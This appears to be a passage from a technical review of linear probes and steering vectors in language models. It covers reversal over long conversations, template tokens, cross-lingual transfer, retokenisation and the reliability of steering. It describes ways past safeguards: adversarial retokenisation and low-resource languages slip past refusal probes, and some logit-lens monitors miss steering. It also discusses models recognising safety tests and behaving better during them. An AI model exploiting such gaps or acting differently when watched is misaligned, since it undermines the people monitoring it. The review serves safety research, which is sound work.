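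Gemma's scores may have reversed when Llama's did not because the assistant in the Gemma conversations had itself been making claims about the topic for several turns, while the Llama prompts described a character or gave biographical details. The position of the text is a less likely reason. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen's team read the assistant's answer, but moving the statements to the assistant's message made no significant difference. Testing the aether claim after a conversation in which the assistant defends it would help to settle the question.

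Better training data may also prevent some reversals. It made the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues work better on unfamiliar characters, but those characters came from system prompts, so the result doesn't show that the probe would keep working through a long conversation.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found signs that a probe can track the answer a model sticks to, even if it is wrong. Tran trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then froze it. The user then asked the model to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. On questions where the answer stayed wrong, the probe's score rose in 79 of 80 cases. The score also rose when a wrong answer became right and fell when a right one became wrong, so it still partly tracked correctness. There was some support for the pattern in Llama-3-8B, but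 in four other models it did not hold on questions left out of the probe's training.

None of these experiments shows how the reversal in Gemma happens. Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and concepts, and they acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism. They also read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not easily test whether the factuality direction influences Gemma's answers. The steering experiment doesn't test this either, because it used a different direction at an earlier token. Asking the question may itself have changed the role the model was playing.

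### Movement along a direction that keeps its meaning

Activations change throughout a text even without role-play. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text. A probe fitted on short prompts will therefore be applied to somewhat different activations late in a conversation. Gemma's scores on generic questions stayed fairly stable, so this difference doesn't necessarily reverse the probe's ranking.

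A changing score can also be informative if the direction still means the same thing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activation when playing many other characters from its average activation as an ordinary assistant. They then tracked three models along this direction in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

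The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This fits the rapid swings in Gemma's scores, though each user message also depended on the conversation before it. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful response to the next message, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

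Lu and colleagues used this direction for a conditional form of steering, which they call activation capping. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value they allow, the rule is

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v·h is already at least τ, the activation doesn't change. If τ is 3 and v·h is 1, the rule adds 2 units of v. Unlike in ordinary steering, the amount added depends on the current activation. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a dangerous character, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. Capping relies on the direction keeping its meaning. If a conversation reversed the direction's effect, as the chakra conversation did with Gemma's steering vector,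 the rule would push the model further from its normal behaviour.

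## Do formatting, language and tokenisation affect what a probe reads?

A probe's score can change even when the meaning of a text stays the same, because the format, the language and the way the tokeniser splits the words all affect the activations. The size of the effect depends on which token the probe reads and on how varied its training data was.

### The token a probe reads

Many probes for harmful requests read a single token at the end of the prompt. In a chat system, that token usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed set of markers around each message. In Llama 3.1, five tokens separate the user's last word from the model's reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. A probe on the last token therefore reads the blank line, whose activation contains information about the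 request only because attention has carried it there.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for a refusal direction at each of these five tokens and found that the first and last worked best. If a developer fits a probe on the last token of templated prompts and then applies it to text without the template, the probe reads the request's final word or punctuation mark instead, at a point where the model isn't about to start a reply. A new template with a different final marker creates a similar mismatch.

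One token can also carry several kinds of information. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect harmful requests and another to predict, from the last prompt token, whether the model's reply would be unsafe. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the first probe correctly gave a high score (0.998) and the second a low one (0.069). The second probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it did more than recognise harmful requests.

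In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues compared four reading positions: the middle of the prompt, its last token, the first token of the reply, and the average of the reply's first eight tokens. The AUROC for predicting unsafe replies differed by less than 0.01 between the best prompt position and the best reply position. But the test prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. A probe could have used this information at several positions, which might hide a real difference between the positions.

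A probe that reads only the last token can also miss a harmful request that it would detect at other tokens. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that last-token probes missed many harmful requests surrounded by other text. Whenever Doda could locate the original request in a missed prompt, the same probe flagged it at the request's own tokens. Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every harmful prompt but also flagged every harmless prompt from XSTest. A classifier that modelled how activations changed over the whole prompt caught most of the harmful prompts that the last-token probe had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest than that probe did.

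What a probe can read at a token also depends on what the model has to write next. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers. Some models wrote the answer as one token, and others wrote it digit by digit, starting with the units. At the equals sign, linear probes could read all three digits of the answer in the single-token models, but only the units digit in the digit-by-digit models. The format of the input numbers made little difference. A probe design that works on one model may therefore fail on another whose tokeniser splits the output differently, even if both models give the right answer.

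### Does the probe detect a test or the look of one?

A model that can recognise safety tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave better during them than in public use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared such probes with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens. Those comparisons don't rule out that the probes detect the prompt's layout instead, since benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as a question followed by four lettered options.

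*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the effect of a prompt's layout from the effect of its purpose. The ordinary probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests of similar length. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote some of the users' requests in the layout of benchmark questions. The training data for a second, paired probe included both layouts in each class. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged as a test, using the last token at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

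| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in a formal, academic style without changing their layout, the ordinary probe flagged almost none of them, so the layout had evidently caused the false alarms. The results were similar at every layer tested.

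The ordinary probe may still have read the model correctly, because a model might take any multiple-choice question for a test. The probe would then be wrong only about where the request came from. The paired probe's success is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 had written all the benchmark-style requests from users, and all the casual test prompts came from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise those two sources. Devbunova's held-out prompts came from the same sources and couldn't rule this out. The opening line of a dialogue also gives a model little reason to suspect a test.

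Matched pairs are another way to control for layout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair matched for task, style, length and topic. One prompt presented the task as a user's request and the other as part of a test. This removes layout as a clue, but the probe could still learn to detect words such as "benchmark" instead of the model's judgement about whether it is being tested.

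### Probes in other languages

Translation changes nearly every token but should preserve the meaning. In a five-week student project, Wiryadi (2026) translated the test data for McKenzie's high-stakes probes into Indonesian, a language absent from the probes' training data. Without retraining, mean AUROC fell only from 0.9046 to 0.8957 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic training texts to realistic test data had caused a much larger drop (6% to 13%). The training messages already covered several languages, which may have helped.

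In a larger study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) computed a harmfulness direction from ten widely used languages and applied it to 13 others on three models. Even in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Khmer, which each make up less than 0.1% of a large web archive, the direction's AUROC was mostly above 0.85. But the models refused only 43.9% of harmful requests in those languages, compared with 87.9% in the widely used ones.

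Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in widely used languages. A threshold chosen on the widely used languages could therefore miss many harmful prompts in low-resource ones. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each class in the new language often improved classification. Low-resource languages also needed a larger steering coefficient to reach their maximum refusal rate.

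In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that such results look good partly because the harmless prompts are too easy to tell from the harmful ones. They fitted probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. The easy test compared harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The table gives AUROCs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for English and five of the nine languages.

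| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. The paper calls both groups of XSTest prompts safe, but their sizes match those of the benchmark's harmful and harmless sets.

Balani and Panda conclude that the models represent harmfulness less well in low-resource languages. However, they never fitted a probe in those languages, so the signal may have moved to another direction instead of weakening. Poor translation could also have lowered AUROC. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well when translated back into English, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two, so general translation quality is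 unlikely to explain the drop. But the comparison counted matching strings of characters, so it could miss a mistranslation of the one word that made a prompt harmful.

The number of tokens per word may also matter. Qwen's tokeniser used about eight Telugu tokens for each word of the equivalent English text, and languages that needed more tokens tended to have larger drops. But Hindi and Amharic both needed about five, and the drop was 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce training data.

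Mixing languages within a request caused a more severe failure, bringing the performance of Li and colleagues' harmfulness probes close to chance. Retraining the probes on ten languages lowered the mean AUROC by 0.006, so a lack of languages in the training data doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

### Refusal directions in other languages

Refusal directions transfer well between languages in which the model usually refuses harmful requests. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and found that the refusal directions for the different languages were nearly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations stopped it from complying with harmful requests in most of the languages. In Yoruba, compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

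*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but the model still complied with 41% in Bashkir (down from 88%) and 43% in Tajik (down from 92%).

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik worked much worse than the English one. Removing either from the model's activations did not reduce refusals even in the language it came from. This is likely because a difference in means captures refusal only if the model usually refuses harmful prompts, which it seldom did in these two languages. Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. However, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%.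 The study used only one model, so it's unclear whether either the general pattern or this exception holds for others.

### One text, many tokenisations

A tokeniser normally splits a given text in only one way, called the text's canonical tokenisation, but other sequences of tokens can spell the same text. For example, a tokeniser that has a single token for "cats" may also have tokens for "ca" and "ts". Each of the three gaps between the letters in "cats" can either be a boundary between tokens or not, so there are up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to split the word. Each extra letter doubles the maximum. Retokenisation means giving the model one of the alternative splits.

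Most users can't choose the split because the service runs the tokeniser, but small changes in spelling can have a similar effect. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of Llama 2's tokeniser, which splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Retokenisation is more useful to experimenters than misspelling or translation because it leaves the text unchanged. A text-only baseline would give both versions the same score, so any change in a probe's score must come from the split.

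### How a model puts split words back together

Models can often cope with unusual word splits because their early and middle layers reassemble the pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) randomly split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token into two to five pieces. At each layer, they compared the activation at the last piece with the vectors the model assigns to whole tokens before its first layer. The original word was the closest match more than 80% of the time by layer 15, and it was the closest match in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words.

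Attention starts this process by carrying information from the earlier pieces to the last one. Kaplan and colleagues found that, in words the tokeniser normally splits, the last piece drew more on the preceding tokens than a one-token word did in the first two layers after the input, and less in later layers. The feedforward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, then added information about the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the same two steps in Llama 2 7B to a single early layer.

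Models can also reassemble words to some extent when they receive text one letter at a time. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 2 to 9 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but by 31 to 36 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the reassembled words from the activations in early layers reduced accuracy, as did blocking attention between letters of the same word. The models therefore used the reassembled words to answer the questions.

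The amount of reassembly doesn't fully explain the differences between models. At its best layer, Qwen had recovered only 51% to 55% of the original tokens, compared with 56% to 71% for Llama, yet Qwen lost far less accuracy.

Reassembly should protect some probes from changes in tokenisation more than others. In the middle layers, the last piece of a split word has an activation similar to the whole word's, so a probe reading that token may give nearly the same score. A probe in the first few layers reads the pieces before the model has joined them. A probe that averages over all tokens also includes the earlier pieces, which the canonical tokenisation doesn't have.

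### What random splits do to a refusal probe

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested probes on retokenised prompts in the open model OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They fitted a refusal probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a topic probe to sort harmful prompts into six topics, such as fraud and malware. They trained both probes on canonically tokenised prompts, using activations at the last template token in layer 32.

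On 63 held-out harmful prompts, random retokenisation reduced the frozen refusal probe's accuracy from 1.000 to 0.603, so the probe classed about 25 of them as harmless. The topic probe's accuracy fell from 0.762 to 0.571, still well above the 0.35 from always guessing the most common topic. Each of these prompts had many splits. In a separate test, one or two splits lowered a refusal probe's accuracy only to 0.987.

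The refusal figures cover only harmful prompts, so they give the probe's miss rate but not its false positive rate. Retokenisation may have lowered the scores of harmless prompts too, and if so, a new threshold might recover much of the accuracy. Wolf and colleagues argue that the signal disappeared rather than moved, because a refitted probe did no better on the original model. But they fitted that probe on canonical prompts too, so it could not show whether retokenisation had moved the signal. Fitting a probe on retokenised prompts would be a better test.

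Tokenisations chosen to make the model comply lowered the refusal probe's accuracy further, to 0.317, but harmed the topic probe no more than random ones did. Wolf and colleagues used 80 such prompts that had produced unsafe replies to test whether the model could still refuse. They computed a difference-in-means direction from canonically tokenised harmful and harmless prompts and added it at layer 16, from the last prompt token onwards. The model then refused 78.7% of the requests, and unsafe replies fell to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals.

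The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the right signal. This steering would be too indiscriminate to use as a defence, because the same steering strength made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts in an earlier set of tests. Wolf and his co-authors did not repeat the steering test on randomly retokenised prompts.

### Training a model to ignore the split

Consistency training fine-tunes a model to treat different versions of a prompt in the same way. Wolf and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and gave it each prompt in canonical form. The model in training received random retokenisations of the same prompt and learned to match the copy. In one version of the method it matched the copy's probabilities for the next token, and in another it matched the copy's activations by minimising

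distance = |h(retokenised) − h₀(canonical)|² / |h₀(canonical)|²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the frozen copy. The researchers measured this distance at the last prompt token and averaged it over all layers. Dividing by the squared length of h₀ stops layers with large activations from dominating the average.

After training, the frozen refusal probe had an accuracy of 0.921 on tokenisations chosen against the model trained to match probabilities, and 0.984 on those chosen against the model trained to match activations, compared with 0.317 before training. The signal must therefore have stayed largely along its original direction.

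This worked only when the training data included harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone removed about three-quarters of the final-layer distance between retokenised and canonical activations for harmful prompts, but the probe's accuracy rose only to 0.333. The remaining distance may have included most of the shift that retokenisation caused along the probe's direction.

All these probing and steering results come from one model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The researchers also applied consistency training to Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which made both less likely to comply with retokenised harmful requests, but they did not test probes on either. Training to match activations lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 5 percentage points for OLMo and 54 for Gemma.

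## Does a steering vector work on every prompt?

A steering vector that makes a behaviour more likely on average can still make it less likely on many individual prompts, and for some behaviours on almost half. Researchers have found measurements that partly predict which behaviours a vector will change, but they know much less about which prompts it will fail on.

### Measuring the effect on each prompt

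Most of this research uses questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The difference between the two answers' logits measures the model's preference:

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured m at seven values of the steering coefficient α between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They called the slope of that line, the change in m per unit increase in α, the steerability. A negative steerability means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

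The table shows an invented example with three prompts.

| Prompt | m at α = −1 | m at α = 0 | m at α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −7 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Steering with α = 1 raises the average m from −1 to 1, so the vector works on average. But on prompt C the model already scored the answer with the behaviour higher, and steering makes it score the other answer higher. If m keeps changing linearly with α, increasing α to 2 raises the average to 3 but lowers m on prompt C to −3.

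### How often steering backfires

Panickssery and colleagues reported average effects when they introduced contrastive activation addition. Tan and colleagues applied the same method to 40 datasets, where most questions were about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to risk, and measured the effect on each question separately. In every dataset, some questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction. In several datasets, almost half did. In some datasets, the questions formed two distinct groups, and steering moved the answers in one group the wrong way.

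The multiple-choice format caused part of this variation. The researchers had balanced the training data so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No, but the vectors still tended to work better for one letter or word than the other. Steering worked better when that answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A in one about a model's self-awareness. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Open-ended requests have no answer letters, so it may not matter outside multiple-choice tests, but Tan and colleagues suspect that there are other biases like it.

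Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering with a coefficient of 1 lowered m on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. They counted every decrease in m, however small, so the model may have given the same answer with and without steering in many of these cases.

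Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding an instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer usually stayed easy. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.891 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Rank correlation only measures how well the datasets kept their order, and the effects themselves were smaller on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

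The same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, though they compared only two models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods were DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which capture a task from worked examples in a prompt. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. These results don't contradict Tan's, which came from a different method, contrastive activation addition, but they are a reason to test a steering method on each new model.

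### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

Contrastive activation addition computes the steering vector v by averaging the activation differences dᵢ, one for each training question i. Braun and colleagues measured how well these differences agree by averaging the cosine similarity between each dᵢ and v.

Suppose one dataset has the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another has (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both give v = (2, 0), but the average cosine similarity between v and the differences is 0.89 in the first dataset and 0.32 in the second, where v describes neither difference well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, points out that this measure depends on how the activations are paired, although v does not.

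Braun and colleagues also measured how well v separates the two classes of activation. They projected each activation onto v and computed

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the two classes along v, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4. If both standard deviations are 4, d′ is only 1 and the classes overlap heavily. For bell-shaped distributions, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.76.

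Datasets with higher agreement or better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering worked in reverse. The thesis argues that steering becomes unreliable when one fixed direction is too simple to describe how the model represents the behaviour. Low agreement could also come from the data, for example if the questions in one dataset test several behaviours. Distinguishing these explanations by measuring activations would require better questions to compare.

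### Predicting success before steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = |v|² / (total variance of one class + total variance of the other)

The total variance sums the variance of every coordinate, whereas d′ includes only variation along v. The researchers also tested the agreement measure and two that are more complicated. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the classes, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences dᵢ occupy. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability.

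| Measure | Range across six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with v | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

With all models combined, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounted for about 58% of its variation. Vector length might explain some of this, because a longer v raises the ratio and, unless the researcher rescales v, also makes the slope steeper. But the agreement measure doesn't depend on length and did almost as well, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

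To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between v and the true direction, and was much less closely related to the number of other active features. This suggests that when the ratio is high, the data have yielded the right direction, at least for concepts that have a single direction, as the artificial one did by design.

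*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a different predictor, based on the logit lens. The logit lens takes an intermediate activation and converts it directly into logits with the model's final step, skipping the layers in between. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then gets the highest logit, and it requires no training. Billa used steering vectors to push a model towards a particular one-word answer and measured their effect as the rise in that answer's probability.

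Across 24 concepts and five models, the logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with the largest steering effect (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91). On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points for a concept about continents, where the logit lens reached 70% accuracy. The rise was typically less than one point for concepts about odd and even numbers with accuracy below 5%.

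Billa controlled for differences between tasks by giving each concept two possible answers, similar numbers of examples and consistent wording. Among five groups of concepts without these controls, the correlation was only 0.18. Layer depth is another confounder because both logit-lens accuracy and steering effects tend to increase in later layers. When Billa held the layer constant in the five groups, the correlation between accuracy and steering effect across layers was 0.51.

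The correlations are also high partly because they include concepts that the logit lens could hardly read and that steering hardly changed. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to 0.50–0.52 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84–0.93 on the other three models. Billa attributes the difference to model size, but Qwen-1.5B, one of the three models where the correlation stayed high, is the smallest of the five.

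The signal-to-noise ratio indicates whether the training examples define a clear direction, while the logit lens indicates whether the model's final step can already decode the answer. Neither study compared the two predictors on the same data. Both studies predicted average effects, so a vector with a good score could still have the opposite effect on individual prompts.

### Different vectors with the same effect

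Braun and colleagues compared seven types of training prompt, which were the usable combinations of three features: one of the two answers at the end, an instruction at the start to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Every type produced a vector with a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. But the vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

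Sampling error can't explain these differences. Vectors computed from new samples of 200 to 500 examples for the same type of prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same type of prompt varied too much to show any differences between prompt types.

Results like these raise the problem of non-identifiability, which means that different steering vectors can have the same measured effects. Weak steering changes m by roughly α(g·v), where g again lists how strongly m responds to each coordinate. If g·u = 0 on every tested prompt, then weak steering with v or v + u changes m by about the same amount on all of them.

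For example, let v = (2, 0) and u = (0, 3). If g = (1, 0) on every tested prompt, both v and v + u raise m by 2, so their test results are identical. On a new kind of prompt where g = (1, −1), v still raises m by 2, but v + u lowers it by 1.

Such a u always exists when there are fewer tested prompts than coordinates. A test with 500 questions gives 500 conditions, each g·u = 0, while an activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates. At least 3,596 independent directions therefore satisfy all 500, as long as steering is weak enough for the approximation to hold. Measuring more outputs on each prompt adds conditions and leaves fewer directions.

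*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument about the logits of all possible next tokens. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a random perpendicular vector u of length 1 to each vector v, then used classifiers to score the text that the models wrote with v and with v + u. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible difference.

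This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a vector of length 1 may be tiny compared with v, and adding it would then make little difference in any direction. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the random vector u as long as v and measured the change in the logits. Adding u to v then changed Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as much as adding v alone had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much. In another test, the difference between v and v + u reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on familiar kinds of prompt.

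Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated that over 85% of the dimensions in activation space have no effect on the output. They based this on the activations of 200 prompts, which varied along 57 to 63 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. But activations from 200 prompts can't vary along more than 200 directions, however many the model uses. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the remaining directions leave the output unchanged. The mathematical argument still holds, but the experiments don't show how many directions are interchangeable.

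*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more evidence that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to whether they have similar effects. Nadaf extracted function vectors for 12 tasks, such as finding antonyms or naming capitals, using eight differently worded templates for each task. Most vectors also worked with the other templates. On Llama-3.1-8B, when the template changed, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 79.3% for past tenses and from 83.3% to 65.6% for translation into Spanish, but rose slightly for plurals. After accounting for the task, a vector's cosine similarity to the new template's own vector explained at most a further 1.1% of the variation in transfer. The vector's accuracy on its original template predicted transfer much better.

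### Why reading and steering come apart

A direction that separates two classes for a probe may not work for steering, because later layers may not respond to it. Suppose the class averages differ by (4, 0), but m depends only on the second coordinate, so g = (0, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) can separate the classes, yet steering with (4, 0) doesn't change m. Steering with (0, 4) raises m by 4, although the second coordinate gives a probe no information about the class.

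Steering can fail even when a probe is accurate. Billa found that logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-2B were over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on scenarios in which a model had a reason to lie. Adding the probe's direction with a coefficient of 2 made the model slightly less likely, rather than more likely, to judge a transcript deceptive, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

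The best layers for steering can also differ from the best layers for reading. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and high-stakes situations, while reading worked best at layers 19 and 20 respectively. For deception, the best reading layer was among the best steering layers. The researchers chose all these layers using the difference in means, so other methods might have given different ones.

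Nadaf found that steering sometimes succeeded where the logit lens failed to find the correct answer. He tested the 12 tasks on six models, giving 72 combinations, and counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. He counted the logit lens as successful if the correct answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens on more than 10% of unsteered prompts. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in 10, only the logit lens in 3, and neither in 1. The largest gap was in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a task that asked for a word's first letter, where steering reached 96% accuracy, compared with 4.7% for the logit lens.

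A function vector can work this way because it specifies a task rather than an answer. Nadaf's vectors usually worked best in early layers, and the later layers then computed the answer. Billa's vectors pushed the model towards a particular word, so they worked best in late layers, close to the model's final step. This difference limits how widely Billa's predictor applies. Billa advises against steering if logit-lens accuracy is below 5% at every layer, which would have excluded Nadaf's first-letter vector.

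"Not decodable" in Nadaf's title mainly means that he could not read the answer with the logit lens. Small neural networks trained on the activations recovered information about the answer in five of the ten combinations. Three of the other five involved naming an object's colour. For those three, the test couldn't show whether the activations contained the colour, because there are so few common colours that even a network trained on shuffled answers had the right one among its top ten guesses at least 88% of the time.

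A monitor that uses the logit lens could detect steering in one model and miss it in another. In Llama and Gemma, the logit lens still could not read the answers to these tasks after steering had changed the output. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, however, steering raised the logit lens's success on the colour task from 1.2% to 91.8%.

The measured effect also depends on what the researcher asks the model to do. When Bajwa and Poesio steered towards sycophancy on arithmetic questions with a coefficient of 1, an automated judge's sycophancy score for the replies rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10. But when they asked the steered model to judge whether an existing reply was sycophantic, its verdict moved in the opposite direction. The steered model's arithmetic replies also became much less coherent, so this was not a good way to control the model.

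### Choosing better targets or varying the dose

A developer can use these predictors to avoid concepts and layers where steering is likely to fail. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate. For four of the five groups of concepts, this produced at least 99.7% of the effect of steering at the best layer, but for geography it produced only 0.1%. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had little or no effect. But for three of the four successes, the predictor chose the second-to-last layer, so always steering there would have worked just as well for those three.

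Choosing the layer this way also reduced side effects. Billa divided the rise in the target answer's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, so a higher ratio is better. For arithmetic, the ratio was 0.84 at the chosen layer and 0.094 at the middle layer. Logit-lens accuracy on Qwen-1.5B predicted steering effects on Llama-3.1-8B with a rank correlation of 0.85, so developers can screen concepts on a small model first.

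None of this changes the fact that ordinary steering adds the same vector to every prompt. Input-dependent steering lets the change vary with the activation. Braun and colleagues mention several methods that multiply the activation by a matrix, which in general form gives

h′ = Ah + b

Ordinary steering is the special case where A leaves h unchanged and b = αv. Braun and colleagues did not test the more general methods and are unsure whether their findings apply to them.

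A simple input-dependent rule moves every activation to the same position t along v. If v has length 1, the rule is

h′ = h + (t − v·h)v

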